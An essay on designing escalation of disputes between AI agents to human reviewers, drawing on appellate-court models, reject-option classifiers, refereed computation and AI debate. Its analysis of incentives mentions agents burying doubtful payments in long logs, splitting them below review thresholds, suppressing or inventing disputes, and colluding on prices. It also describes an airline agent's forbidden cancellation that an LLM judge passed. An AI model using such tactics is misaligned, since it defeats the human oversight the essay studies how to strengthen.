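# Which disputes between AI agents should reach a human reviewer

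## What a dispute between AI agents is, and who can send it to a human

An AI agent is a software system, now usually running on a large language model, that takes actions for somebody, such as searching, changing database records, negotiating and placing orders. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A dispute between AI agents arises when agents that work for different principals, or that check the same piece of work, reach incompatible positions. Escalation means passing a case from the agents to a human reviewer, who can decide it. A trigger is the condition that causes an escalation, such as a disagreement, a sum of money or a random draw.

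Human reviewers are scarce because companies deliberately give agents more work than their staff could ever read in full. Sending every doubtful case to a person would lose most of the benefit of using agents, but without any human review the agents' mistakes would remain. Courts have long handled a similar problem by letting only a few cases go to a higher judge, and much of the vocabulary for agent disputes comes from courts.

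### Failed deals, conflicting verdicts and quarrels after the fact

People use the word "dispute" for at least three situations, and a human reviewer has a different job in each.

Sometimes two agents cannot agree on terms. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments at the software company Salesforce, had a buyer's agent and a seller's agent bargain over ten features of a car purchase, including price, warranty, trade-in and delivery date. When the sellers' agents were told what the buyer cared about most, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 22%. The informed agents could name the other side's priorities with over 70% accuracy but were poor at trading one concession for another. Sellers conceded the preferred model, colour and interior, while the final price moved by less than $1,000.

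A negotiation can also fail when neither agent has made a mistake. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models two agents that follow the same fairness rule but hold different estimates of what the product is worth to the buyer. In an invented example, a machine costs the seller $60 to supply, both agents know this, and both have orders to split the gain equally. The seller's agent infers from its data that the machine is worth $100 to the buyer, so it asks for $80. The buyer's agent has private information that puts the value at $76, so it will pay no more than $68. They do not trade, although any price between $60 and $76 would have left both principals better off. In Xie's model, outside verification can make such a deal possible, but only if it covers the point in dispute, which here is the machine's value to the buyer. Proof that the seller's agent had followed its pricing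 rule would not help. A human who receives such a case may find no error to correct, but can loosen an agent's instructions or decide that no deal is the right result.

When two evaluators judge the same item and reach different verdicts, there is usually a right answer. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a customer who asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The agent cancels it, although the airline's policy forbids this, and the conversation ends politely. An LLM judge (a language model that reads the transcript and returns pass or fail) passes the episode, while a script that compares the airline's database with the correct end state fails it. Im ran 2,160 simulated episodes in airline and retail customer service, and the judge and the script agreed on only 56.2% of them. Human annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent had made a forbidden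 change. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on what it had been given to read, and a stronger judge still passed 6.

The two evaluators in that comparison disagreed because the judge had read the conversation and the script had checked the database. Only one of them was a language model, so this was not quite a dispute between agents, but agents can disagree for the same reason. A person with the policy and the booking record could have resolved the disagreement quickly. Disputes over content moderation can be harder. In *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), several AI agents judge the same post, each with a prompt that gives it a different perspective. The method compares their justifications as well as their conclusions, because two agents can reach the same ruling for unrelated reasons. If human annotators also disagree about a post, a reviewer may have to decide without any record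 that could settle the question.

Other disputes concern a transaction that has already happened. Hospital billing is probably the largest example, or the nearest thing to one. A hospital treats a patient and sends the insurer a claim, the insurer denies it, and the two argue about who should pay for the care already given. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurers use AI to help decide on claims, while hospitals use it to gather clinical records, fill in the insurers' forms and draft appeal letters. It cites a 2024 survey in which 44% of large US health insurers reported using AI to adjudicate claims. *Battle of the Bots intensifies over denials* (2026), published by HFMA, the trade association for hospital finance staff, reports that a first denial sometimes arrives within seconds of the claim. Many of these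 tools only advise a human clerk, and Mello and colleagues warn that there is little solid evidence on how widely insurers and hospitals use them. Still, the exchange already resembles a dispute between agents, because one system asserts that the contract requires payment and another asserts that it does not.

The reviewer has to reconstruct what the agents did. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, from the American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR), lists what may be unclear: what an agent agreed to, on whose authority and under what terms. Some marketplaces avoid this inquiry by setting a default outcome. Abbababa, for example, returns the buyer's money when a provider submits no proof of delivery in time. Some harms fall outside any transaction. *AI-on-AI Incidents*, from the private arbitration and mediation company JAMS, describes a hypothetical procurement agent that interacts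 badly with the pricing system of a company with which its principal has no contract. The two sides would have no terms to interpret and would not have accepted a reviewer beforehand.

### Who can start an escalation

A dispute can reach a human reviewer because a party asks for review, a fixed rule requires it, or the reviewer picks it from a list.

The party that asks for human review may be the agent itself or its principal. Agents already hand decisions to people on their own initiative. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and classified why it stopped. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches; 11% of stops were to request approval before an action. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on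 the simplest. These sessions involved no opposing agent, but they show that an agent can ask for human input itself, though Anthropic cautioned that it may not do so at the right moments. Where money is at stake, designers tend to reserve the formal step for people. For example, *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol for disputes between agents, lets an agent flag a problem but allows only its principal to file a claim.

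Waiting for a party to send a dispute to a human works only if someone notices that something is wrong and cares enough to act.

A fixed rule can send a case to a human without anyone complaining. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a control layer that compares an agent's plan with a risk threshold. If the plan exceeds the threshold, the layer sends a summary to a human approver and suspends the agent until that person accepts or rejects the plan. Other rules depend on the amount of money involved or the type of outcome. Stone's draft moves contested transactions above $1,000 from a panel of AI arbitrators to a human panel, and the law requires many US health plans to have a medical professional review every denial. A random audit sends cases chosen by chance to a human, whether or not anyone disputed them.

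Rules of this kind guarantee that a case reaches a reviewer, but not that the reviewer examines it carefully. Mello and colleagues report mounting concern that the compulsory reviews of insurance denials are too cursory. One worry is that an AI-written summary of the file gives the professional a preconceived idea of the right answer. If a rule sends reviewers more than they can read properly, they may do little more than sign.

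The reviewer can also choose which disputes to review, as a supreme court does when it selects its own cases, or a programmer does when they watch an agent and interrupt it. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They chose when to intervene instead of approving every step. Their most common reason for interrupting was to supply a correction or technical context that the agent had no way to detect was missing.

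These routes combine. A supreme court chooses which cases to hear, but only from those that losing parties bring to it. Whatever the route, a dispute is escalated in the sense used here only if it reaches a human. A draft protocol on the site of the IETF (2025), the body that publishes internet standards, defines the "neutral" who rules on a dispute as a human or an AI system. If an AI system rules, the dispute has been decided without escalation.

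### The court ladder and finality

Suppose a supplier sues a buyer in a US federal court. A trial court hears the witnesses, looks at the evidence and gives judgment. The loser can then take the case to a court of appeals, which has to decide it. This is called an appeal as of right. The court of appeals hears no witnesses and takes no new evidence. It reads the trial record, looks mainly for legal mistakes, and generally overturns a finding of fact only if the finding was clearly erroneous. Whoever loses there can ask the Supreme Court to take the case, but the Court can decline. This is called discretionary review, and the Court exercises it through a procedure called certiorari. If the Court declines, or if nobody asks, the court of appeals' decision stands. It then has finality, meaning that no higher reviewer will reopen it, even if it was wrong.

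Lawyers also use "final" in a weaker sense. The Supreme Court has described a final decision as one that "ends the litigation on the merits" in the trial court (quoted in Mabry, 2019, *Finality in Federal District Judgments for Purposes of Appeal*). This is the kind of decision that a party may appeal. Here, "finality" always has the stronger meaning that review is over.

The ladder has exceptions. U.S. Courts' *Appeals*, the federal judiciary's guide, notes that the Supreme Court must by law hear a small number of cases. It adds that a court of appeals can decide on its own to rehear a case if the ruling may conflict with an earlier one. But parties who settle a civil case give up their right to appeal, so the higher court never learns whether the settlement was fair.

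Each higher level of the U.S. federal courts hears far fewer cases than the one below it. In the year to 30 September 2025, U.S. Courts counted 382,692 new cases in the federal trial courts and 41,824 in the regional courts of appeals, or about one appeal for every nine trial-court filings. The Supreme Court heard argument in 73 cases in its 2024 term, according to the ABA Journal, or about one for every 570 appeals. These ratios are rough, because some appeals come from government agencies and the Supreme Court also takes cases from state courts, but they indicate how often a legal system leaves decisions unreviewed.

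Most decisions AI agents make become final without being escalated. For example, two agents may agree on a payment, which then goes through without a person reviewing it.

### Which disputes, and whether to look only at disputes

The designer of an escalation system has to decide which disputes should go to a human reviewer. When there are more disputes than reviewers can handle, the designer can rank them by the money involved, by how unsure the agents are, or by how many later cases the answer would settle. Nearly all the writing on how higher courts select their cases is about this kind of ranking.

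Whether to draw cases from disputes at all must be decided before ranking them, and this decision is easier to overlook. Even a good ranking cannot bring up a case that never entered the pool. The airline cancellation shows how a case stays out. Im found that the LLM judge, asked twice about the same episode, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. If an airline had used two copies of that judge to check each other, they would almost never have disagreed, and the forbidden cancellations would have gone through with two approvals. A false agreement occurs when two agents accept the same wrong answer, so neither objects.

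Agents can also cause harm by agreeing with each other. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026), from a news outlet that covers the payments industry, raises the possibility that purchasing agents for several buyers agree to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. None of those agents would have a reason to object, and the suppliers harmed by the agreement would have no agent in the conversation to object for them.

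Health insurance gives some idea of how many decisions can go uncontested. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), an analysis of federal data by the health policy organisation KFF, covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance marketplace. Insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of those denials, fewer than 1%, and insurers upheld 66% of those appealed. If 1 in 100 of the unappealed denials were wrong, a rate assumed here only to illustrate scale, patients would have left close to 850,000 wrong denials uncontested, compared with fewer than 100,000 denials that insurers reversed on appeal.

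Nobody knows what share of refusals are wrong, and appeals alone cannot establish it. Mello and colleagues cite a study of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people, in which nearly 82% of appeals against refusals of advance approval succeeded. That figure cannot be applied to all refusals, since people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. Failing to appeal also doesn't necessarily mean that someone accepts the refusal. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert. The cases that are disputed therefore differ systematically from those that are not, which is called a selection effect. It weakens any estimate of the agents' overall error rate based on disputed cases alone.

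### A running example

We can compare triggers using a simple example with invented, round numbers. A buyer and a supplier have a long-running contract with 10,000 deliveries a day. Each has an agent that inspects the records of every delivery and separately judges whether the delivery met the contract. Each agent is wrong 10% of the time. Human reviewers can decide 100 cases a day.

If the two agents give the same answer, it takes effect and is final unless a human reviews it. If they give different answers, they have a conflicting-verdicts dispute, which becomes a dispute over a completed transaction once the buyer withholds payment. Because the question has only two answers, exactly one agent is wrong when they disagree. When they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong, and the verdicts alone are not enough to tell which. The example deliberately does not specify how often both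 agents are wrong about the same delivery.

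## Theories of when a higher reviewer should take a case

### What one review is worth

A review does some good only if the decision is wrong, the mistake matters and the human reviewer puts it right. Multiplying these gives an expected-value rule for escalation. A human should review a case when

chance of error × harm from the error × chance that the human corrects it > value of the review slot

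The slot is worth what the reviewer could achieve by spending the same time on something else. For reviewers with time to spare, that may be little more than their wages. When there is a queue, as in the delivery example (100 reviews for 10,000 deliveries), the slot is worth as much as the best case they would have to leave out.

Suppose, in two hypothetical cases, that a human reviewer corrects an error 80% of the time. In the first, two agents disagree about a $20 refund, and the current decision has a 50% chance of being wrong, so a review is worth 0.5 × $20 × 0.8 = $8. In the second, two agents agree on a $50,000 contract, but 2% of such contracts contain a mistake that would cost the whole amount, so a review is worth 0.02 × $50,000 × 0.8 = $800. A system that escalated only disagreements would send the refund to the human and approve the contract without review.

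In this rule, disagreement between two agents is evidence only about the chance of error. By itself, it doesn't increase the money at stake or make the human better at finding the mistake. Here a dispute raises the chance of error from 2% to 50%, so the human should review an agreed case ahead of a disputed one if it involves more than 25 times as much money. Payments in an ordinary business differ by far more than that.

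The rule needs a correction because reviewers also overturn correct decisions. Suppose the reviewer overturns 5% of them, and each of these mistakes costs as much as the error the review was meant to catch. The expected loss for the refund is 0.5 × 0.05 × $20, or 50 cents. For the contract it is 0.98 × 0.05 × $50,000, or $2,450, which is three times the benefit of the review. Reviewing the contract is worthwhile only if the reviewer overturns fewer than about 1.6% of correct decisions. Nearly all agreed decisions in this example are correct, so a careless reviewer can do much more damage among them than among the disputed ones.

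The idea is older than AI agents. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out when a pattern recognition system, such as one that reads handwritten digits, should decline to answer. The machine estimates the probability of each answer and gives the most likely one if it is probable enough. Otherwise it rejects the case, which a person can then handle. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that the aim is to minimise the expected loss, so the threshold depends on the loss from each error and each rejection. If a misread digit costs $10 and having a person check it costs $1, the machine should reject whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. This is the escalation rule for the special case in which every error does the same harm and the human is always right. If the human corrected only 80% of the errors, the threshold would rise to 12.5%.

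Statisticians later brought the harm from errors and the human's skill back into the theory. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) give the example of tumour diagnosis, where a machine should be able to withhold an answer because a misdiagnosis has severe consequences and a reliable diagnosis takes expertise. A more recent branch of machine learning, called learning to defer, trains a model on the human's record as well as its own. The model then hands over the cases the human is more likely to get right, which may not be the ones where its confidence is lowest. For example, if the model is right 60% of the time on some type of case and the human is right 55% of the time, the model should keep those cases.

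All these methods need a decent estimate of the chance of error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. A confidently wrong agent never reaches any threshold, which is a good reason to use a second agent's disagreement as separate evidence. Only experiments can establish how well that or any other signal tracks real errors.

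The expected-value rule also treats the chance of error as fixed. In an organisation that chance varies, because people decide differently when they expect a review, and people who want or fear one change what the reviewer sees. Economists and political scientists have built models of courts around this problem.

### Appeals by the party who lost

A higher court usually knows less about a case than the litigants do. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) bases an argument for appeals on this difference. In its model, a first tribunal sometimes errs, the litigants have information about whether it did, and the loser can pay to have an appeals tribunal reconsider the decision.

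Suppose, for illustration, that $1,000 is at stake and an appeal costs $300. A party who lost because of a mistake wins on appeal 80% of the time, so the appeal is worth $800 to them and they bring it. A party who deserved to lose wins only 10% of the time, so the appeal is worth $100 to them and they don't bring it. The appeals tribunal therefore receives the mistakes without having to search for them. Shavell argues that this sorting can make appeals a better investment than improving every trial. He adds that it also explains why disappointed litigants have the right to start an appeal, instead of the higher tribunal choosing which trials to reconsider.

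For AI agents, this implies that an objection is informative when the objecting side knows something the reviewer does not, and when objecting without that knowledge would not be worth the price. With $1,000 at stake, any price between $100 and $800 deters weak appeals but not strong ones. With a $20 refund at stake, the price has to be between $2 and $16. If objecting is free, as it nearly is for software, everyone who loses will object.

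Shavell's argument also depends on the loser knowing that they have been wronged. A principal whose agent accepted a poor price may never find out, and after a false agreement nobody believes they have lost. Settlement removes more cases before they reach a reviewer, much as the Priest-Klein model of litigation describes for trials.

Edward Schwartz's *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* questioned a different assumption of Shavell's, that the appeals judge looks only at what happened at trial and infers nothing from the fact that somebody appealed. Shavell (1996) answered in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* that he did not find the criticisms problematic. The difficulty is real for agents, though. If only wronged parties appeal, a judge who knows this could reverse every decision without opening the file. Once judges did so, parties who deserved to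 lose would start appealing too, and an appeal would no longer be evidence of a mistake. Similarly, a human who learns to trust an agent's objections has to keep reading the files, or the objections will stop being reliable.

Shavell (2010) later asked, in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, when a court should screen an appeal briefly before deciding whether to hear it. His answer depends on the appellant's initial chance of success. Below some threshold there should be no appeal, in a middle range the court should screen the case first, and above that range the case should go straight to a full hearing. A reviewer could treat agents' objections the same way, taking a quick look at the middling ones and fully reviewing the strong ones.

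### Auditing a subordinate who knows more

Sometimes a higher reviewer cannot rely on any litigant to object, and the lower decision-maker may be disobeying on purpose. Cameron, Segal and Songer (2000), in *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy*, modelled a higher court in this position. A lower court decides whether to admit evidence from a police search. Both courts would exclude the evidence after a very intrusive search and admit it after a mild one. For searches in between, a liberal lower court wants to exclude the evidence and a conservative higher court wants to admit it.

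The lower court knows everything about the search. The higher court sees the ruling and the public facts, such as whether the police had a warrant or searched a home. It can review the case and learn the rest, but this takes time that it could spend on other cases. If it reverses the ruling, the lower court loses the outcome it wanted and also suffers a penalty, which represents the embarrassment of being reversed.

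The lower court would do as it liked if the higher court never reviewed its rulings. Constant review would make it obey, but the reviews would then be a waste of time. In equilibrium, the higher court reviews suspicious rulings at random, just often enough to leave the lower court indifferent between obeying and disobeying. If disobeying gains the lower court an outcome worth 1 when there is no review and brings a penalty of e when there is one, the review rate that leaves it indifferent is 1/(1 + e). In the worked example of Cameron and colleagues, the penalty is half the value of the outcome, so the higher court reviews two-thirds of the suspicious rulings.

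The lower court disobeys just often enough to make a review worthwhile. In the same example, the burden of a review is half the harm of a wrong decision, and half of the suspicious rulings are wrong. The expected-value rule still applies, but the chance of error now depends on the review policy. If reviews became less burdensome, the lower court would disobey less often.

The formula gives a rough idea of the penalty needed to deter misreporting in the delivery example, where reviewers can check 100 of 10,000 deliveries. If they chose cases at random, the penalty would have to be 99 times what an agent gains by misreporting. If the public record made only 150 deliveries look suspicious, the reviewers could check two-thirds of those, and a penalty of half the gain would be enough.

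The model also implies that a decision against one's own leaning is believable, a result Cameron and colleagues named after President Nixon's visit to China. When a liberal lower court admits the evidence, a conservative higher court never reviews the case, because it would accept any search that a liberal court accepts. Similarly, a supplier's agent that reports the supplier's late delivery probably has the facts right.

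Taken literally, this would make it pointless to review agreements between opposing agents, because every agreement contains a concession. If the buyer's agent and the supplier's agent agree that a delivery met the contract, the buyer's agent has conceded. If they agree that it did not, the supplier's agent has. But the comparison with AI agents is weakest where the model assumes that the lower court knows the facts and goes wrong only on purpose. An agent that misreads a record will make a mistaken concession in good faith. Reviewers who worry about biased agents should therefore look at decisions that favour the agent's own side, and those who also worry about incompetence should look at concessions too.

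The model did fairly well when Cameron and colleagues tested it on 273 search-and-seizure cases that losing parties asked the Supreme Court to review between 1972 and 1986, when the Court was conservative on criminal justice. When the lower court had admitted the evidence, the estimated chance of review was close to zero, rising to about 15% for the most intrusive searches. When a liberal lower court had excluded the evidence, the chance was about 50%. When a more conservative lower court had excluded it, the chance was also about 50% for milder searches, but only about 18% for very intrusive ones. The statistical support for that drop is weak. The test covers one area of law under one chief justice.

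Reviewers can also audit a whole court instead of a single ruling. Lindquist, Haire and Songer, in *Supreme Court Auditing of the US Courts of Appeals*, found that the Supreme Court considers how often a regional court's judges dissent and how often higher courts have reversed it. A company could keep similar records for each agent.

Most of the benefit of such audits may come from cases that nobody reviews. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that a decision-maker who can foresee an appeal will decide well to prevent it, so decisions improve without an appeal taking place. A low number of escalations is therefore hard to interpret, since agents may be behaving well because they expect misbehavior to be caught, or behaving badly without anyone objecting.

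Deterrence also requires a penalty for reversal that matters to the agent. As that penalty shrinks towards zero, the review rate needed to keep the lower court honest rises to 100%. Federal judges care about their reputation with colleagues. An AI agent has no comparable incentive unless its operator creates one, for example by withholding a fee or removing permissions after a reversal, and the agent must then respond to it. Making reversals easier does not fully solve the problem. Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni (2024), in *Reviewing Fast or Slow*, modelled a higher court that can overturn decisions summarily without effort, and found that this can increase obedience but can also distort what lower courts do.

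### Dissent as a signal

US federal appeals normally go to panels of three judges. A judge who disagrees with the other two can publish a dissent, and the higher court can read it before deciding whether to take the case. A dissent is the closest thing courts have to one agent objecting to another's work.

*Speaking Up* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2006) modelled the choice facing an appeals court judge in the minority. Everyone can see the facts on record, but each judge has a private reading of how the law applies. The dissenter can simply register disagreement, or can write a reasoned opinion that reveals this reading and promotes the case for review. Promoting the case is risky because an appeals court's ruling binds only its own region, while a Supreme Court ruling binds the whole country. If the Supreme Court takes the case and sides with the majority, the rule the dissenter opposed will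 apply nationwide.

In one equilibrium, therefore, the dissenter writes a reasoned opinion only when the Supreme Court is likely to reverse, which helps the justices choose cases to review. In another, a dissenter brings a close case to the attention of a justice with opposing views, because each sees a fair chance of winning and wants the ruling to apply everywhere. Two AI agents could have the same reason to cooperate. If a buyer and a supplier keep arguing about whether a delivery at 5:05 counts as on time, both may prefer one human ruling to having the same argument every week.

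Daughety and Reinganum found that restricting access to the higher court makes dissenting judges reveal more, up to a point. A dissenter would have little reason to explain why a case deserved attention if the Supreme Court took every case, and no reason if it took none. A human reviewer who reviews only some objections can therefore expect better reasons from the agents than one who reviews them all.

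Daughety and Reinganum assume that reasoned dissents are truthful, and justify this by noting that federal judges have lifetime appointments and deal with one another repeatedly. The assumption is weak for AI agents, which may appear before a given reviewer only once or return under another name.

Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec (2014), in *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, added the effect of possible dissents on the majority. Their model has a lower court, a potential whistleblower and a higher court. The lower court and the whistleblower know the facts, while the higher court learns them only if it reviews the case. The other two don't know in advance how burdensome a review will be for the higher court, so even a clear breach might go unreviewed. Objecting is a burden for the whistleblower, who may also share the embarrassment if the ruling is reversed.

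In the model, the outcome depends on how readily the whistleblower objects. One who would object only to breaches that the lower court would avoid anyway changes nothing. One who is somewhat readier to object makes the lower court behave better, and no dissent appears because the lower court gives way in advance. Beyond a certain point, the lower court starts to risk committing breaches, and dissents appear. Every further increase in dissenting then makes the lower court obey less, because the higher court can no longer tell whether a dissent concerns a serious breach or a trivial one and so responds to fewer of them. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg once warned of the "danger of crying wolf too often".

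Even perfect information would not let a higher court secure obedience in every case. With the values in Beim and colleagues' illustrations, the equations imply that a lower court facing a fully informed higher court would obey in the more serious 55% of the cases on which the two disagree. In the other 45% it would disobey, gambling that a review was not worth the higher court's time.

In the model, the higher court does better with a whistleblower that is slightly more tolerant than the court itself. One that shares the court's priorities exactly objects too often, even if it counts the burden of review as its own. It decides whether to object only after the lower court has ruled, when one more objection looks worthwhile, and ignores how frequent objections affect the credibility of later ones. This suggests that a company may also do better with a checking agent slightly more tolerant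 than itself. A fixed limit on the number of objections, or a minimum level of harm before the agent can object, might have a similar effect, provided that the designer sets it before any case arises.

For the same reason, the absence of a dissent is ambiguous. Beim and Kastellec, in *The Interplay of Ideological Diversity, Dissents, and Discretionary Review*, found that the potential for a dissent plays a significant part in how panels decide death penalty cases. A unanimous ruling may already be better because a panel member could have dissented.

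### When an agent gains by suppressing or inventing a dispute

The whistleblower's choice in the model of Beim and colleagues comes down to one comparison. Objecting pays when

(gain from a reversal − own share of the penalty) × increase in the chance of review > cost of objecting

An agent will suppress a genuine dispute when it expects to gain little by raising it. This can happen because a reversal would count against the agent, for instance if one operator runs both agents and scores them on how rarely they call on a human. It can also happen because reviewers are so busy that an objection hardly changes the odds of a review.

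Human judges sometimes disagree with the majority without saying so. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) calls this "dissent aversion" and reports fewer dissents in federal appeals courts with heavier caseloads. If agents behaved the same way, they would raise fewer disputes when the system was busiest, and anyone watching the dispute rate would mistake the drop for agreement.

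*Sound the Alarm?* also models a panel of judges who can bargain over how far a ruling leans to one side and whether to publish it. Publishing a ruling makes it a precedent that binds later cases, but also makes review more likely, especially if a judge dissents. The judges may agree on an unpublished decision that a higher court has little reason to notice. Similarly, a buyer's agent might accept a faulty delivery in return for a discount on the next one. This might be sensible business, or it might hide a fault that the buyer would have wanted to know about.

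*Gaming Certiorari* describes how lower courts can also influence whether the Supreme Court takes a case by changing how much work it is to review. They can bury a difficult issue to deter review, or make the case easier to review to attract it. An agent that wants to avoid review could similarly bury a doubtful payment in a long log, or split it into amounts below the threshold for human review. An agent that wants a ruling in its favour can give the reviewer a short file with one clear question.

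An agent can gain by inventing a dispute when objecting costs little and reviewers make mistakes. Beim and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that the higher court learns the truth whenever it reviews a case, so a false objection never succeeds. But real reviewers are fallible, and in the earlier example, a party who deserved to lose $1,000 still had a 10% chance of winning on appeal. If objecting costs a few cents, that party's agent has an incentive to object every time, and a stronger one if the dispute delays a payment.

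Invented disputes also make real misconduct harder to deter, because they lower the chance that it is reviewed. Suppose agents honestly dispute 200 deliveries a day and the reviewers can decide 100. Each dispute has a 50% chance of review, so a penalty equal to the gain from cheating is enough to deter it. If one side adds 800 invented disputes that the reviewers cannot tell from the rest, the chance falls to 10%, and the penalty would have to be nine times the gain.

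The obvious remedy for invented objections is to charge for objecting. Beim and colleagues find that objectors who lose nothing from a reversal should face a higher cost than those who do, and an agent working for an opposing principal loses nothing. A deposit refunded to objectors who win would discourage weak objections at little cost to a party with a strong case. Debate between AI systems also aims to counter invented objections, by making false claims lose before the judge.

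### When to wait for more rulings

In the models so far, review mostly serves to correct one decision. A ruling can also settle every later case that raises the same question. If one human decision on the $20 refund would govern 5,000 others like it, reviewing it is worth 5,000 × $8, or $40,000, far more than reviewing the $50,000 contract. Because such a ruling affects so many cases, it may be better to see how several agents handle the question first, which lawyers call percolation.

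*The Supreme Court and Percolation in the Lower Courts* (Clark and Kastellec, 2013) treats the timing of review as an optimal stopping problem, meaning a choice of when to stop collecting evidence and act. The Supreme Court has to choose between two legal rules and does not know which is better. Lower courts take up the question one after another, and each has some chance of picking the wrong rule. After every ruling, the Court can settle the matter or wait for one more. Each wait does a little harm, and more once the lower courts conflict, because people in different regions then live under different law. Choosing the wrong rule also does harm. The Court stops waiting when the expected benefit of seeing one more ruling is less than the harm of waiting for it.

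Whether the Court should wait to resolve a conflict depends partly on when the conflict arises. Suppose each lower court is right 70% of the time and the Court starts with no opinion. If the first court picks A, the Court should be 70% confident in A. If the second picks B, the Court is back at 50%, which is a strong reason to wait. Now suppose the first five courts all pick A. The Court's confidence is about 98.6%, and a sixth court that picks B only lowers it to about 96.7%, so the Court might as well end the conflict at once.

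In simulations with up to ten rulings, Clark and Kastellec found that a higher court should generally wait if the lower courts conflict early and decide if they conflict late. They also found that waiting is most useful when the lower courts are moderately accurate, because one ruling is enough if they are nearly perfect, and further rulings add little if they are hardly better than chance.

They then looked at 336 conflicts between US appeals courts that the Supreme Court resolved from 1985 to 1995. The Court took the question immediately in 46% of cases when the conflict appeared with the second ruling, and in 71% when it appeared with the seventh. This fits the theory, but the data leave out conflicts that the Court never resolved.

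Clark and Kastellec assume that each lower court rules independently of earlier rulings. Of their assumptions, this one transfers worst to AI agents, because five rulings from copies of one model may amount to a single ruling repeated five times. In the calculation above, five identical copies would leave the Court's confidence at 70%, but counting them as independent would wrongly raise it to 98.6%. Waiting for another ruling is worthwhile only if it comes from an agent that could plausibly make different mistakes.

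Agents also change how much it costs to wait. They would meet the same question hundreds of times in a morning, while an appeals court may take years to reach it. If the refund question comes up 500 times a day, the current answer is as likely to be wrong as right, and each mistake costs $20, then each day of delay costs 500 × 0.5 × $20, or $5,000, in expected mistakes. A day of rulings from several unrelated models might be worth that much. If all the agents run on the same model, the human should rule immediately.

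## Proofs that a judge need check only the disputed step

In the models of courts, a dispute is only a hint that a decision may be wrong, and the reviewer still has to work through the case. But computer scientists have proved that for certain kinds of work, two sides can narrow their disagreement to a single step, the crux, and a referee who checks only that step gets the right answer about the whole. If this were true of everything AI agents do, a company could safely skip human review whenever its agents agreed.

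### Twenty halvings for a million steps

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, considered a client whose computer is too weak to run a long computation, so the client hires several powerful servers to each run it. The client accepts the result if all the servers report the same one, and acts as referee if two of them differ.

Suppose the computation has 1,048,576 steps, and the two servers agree on the starting state but disagree about the final one. The referee asks each of them for the state after step 524,288, the midpoint. If their answers differ, the referee keeps the first half, and if they match, it keeps the second. Either way, the remaining half begins with a state the servers agree on and ends with one they dispute. The referee repeats this until one step is left, which takes 20 halvings, then runs that step to see which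 server got it wrong. A computation of a billion steps would take 30 halvings.

The verdict is right as long as one of the two servers is honest, meaning it ran the computation correctly. Every state an honest server reports is correct, so the state both servers accept just before the disputed step is correct too, and when the referee runs that step, the result must confirm the honest server's answer. If both are dishonest, the referee will still expose one of them, but the other's answer may also be wrong. With more servers, the client still needs only one to be honest, whereas a majority vote would need more than half. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the fuller version of the work, describes a prototype for Windows programs that was tried on commercial cloud servers.

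A computer's full state can be very large, so the servers send a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from it. The guarantee assumes that nobody can find two different states with the same hash. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) explains that, for the last step, one server gives the referee a log of the memory the step used, and the referee recalculates the hash from it. *Verde* (2025) applies the method to machine-learning programs. A single server could instead attach a mathematical proof that its answer is correct, but producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as running the program.

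Two agents that disagree about an invoice total could use the halving search unchanged, since each can rerun the sum. But many of their disputes end in a question no program can settle, such as whether the packaging was adequate.

### Putting a human in the referee's place

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two AI models with a human judge. The models take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each model for winning.

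One of their examples is counting prime numbers, given here with figures. There are 78,498 primes up to one million, but one debater, Alice, claims there are 78,499. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts has to be false. The other debater, Bob, points to a false one, Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds she is making a false claim about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime. Alice could have avoided losing only by giving the true count at the start.

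Debaters can narrow an ordinary argument in the same way. In another of their examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. Each attacks the weakest point in the other's case instead of listing everything there is to say about the two places, so the judge has to follow only one line of argument.

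Irving and colleagues proved that if two competing agents play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any question a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomically long time. (This class of questions is called PSPACE.) They also ran a small test in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

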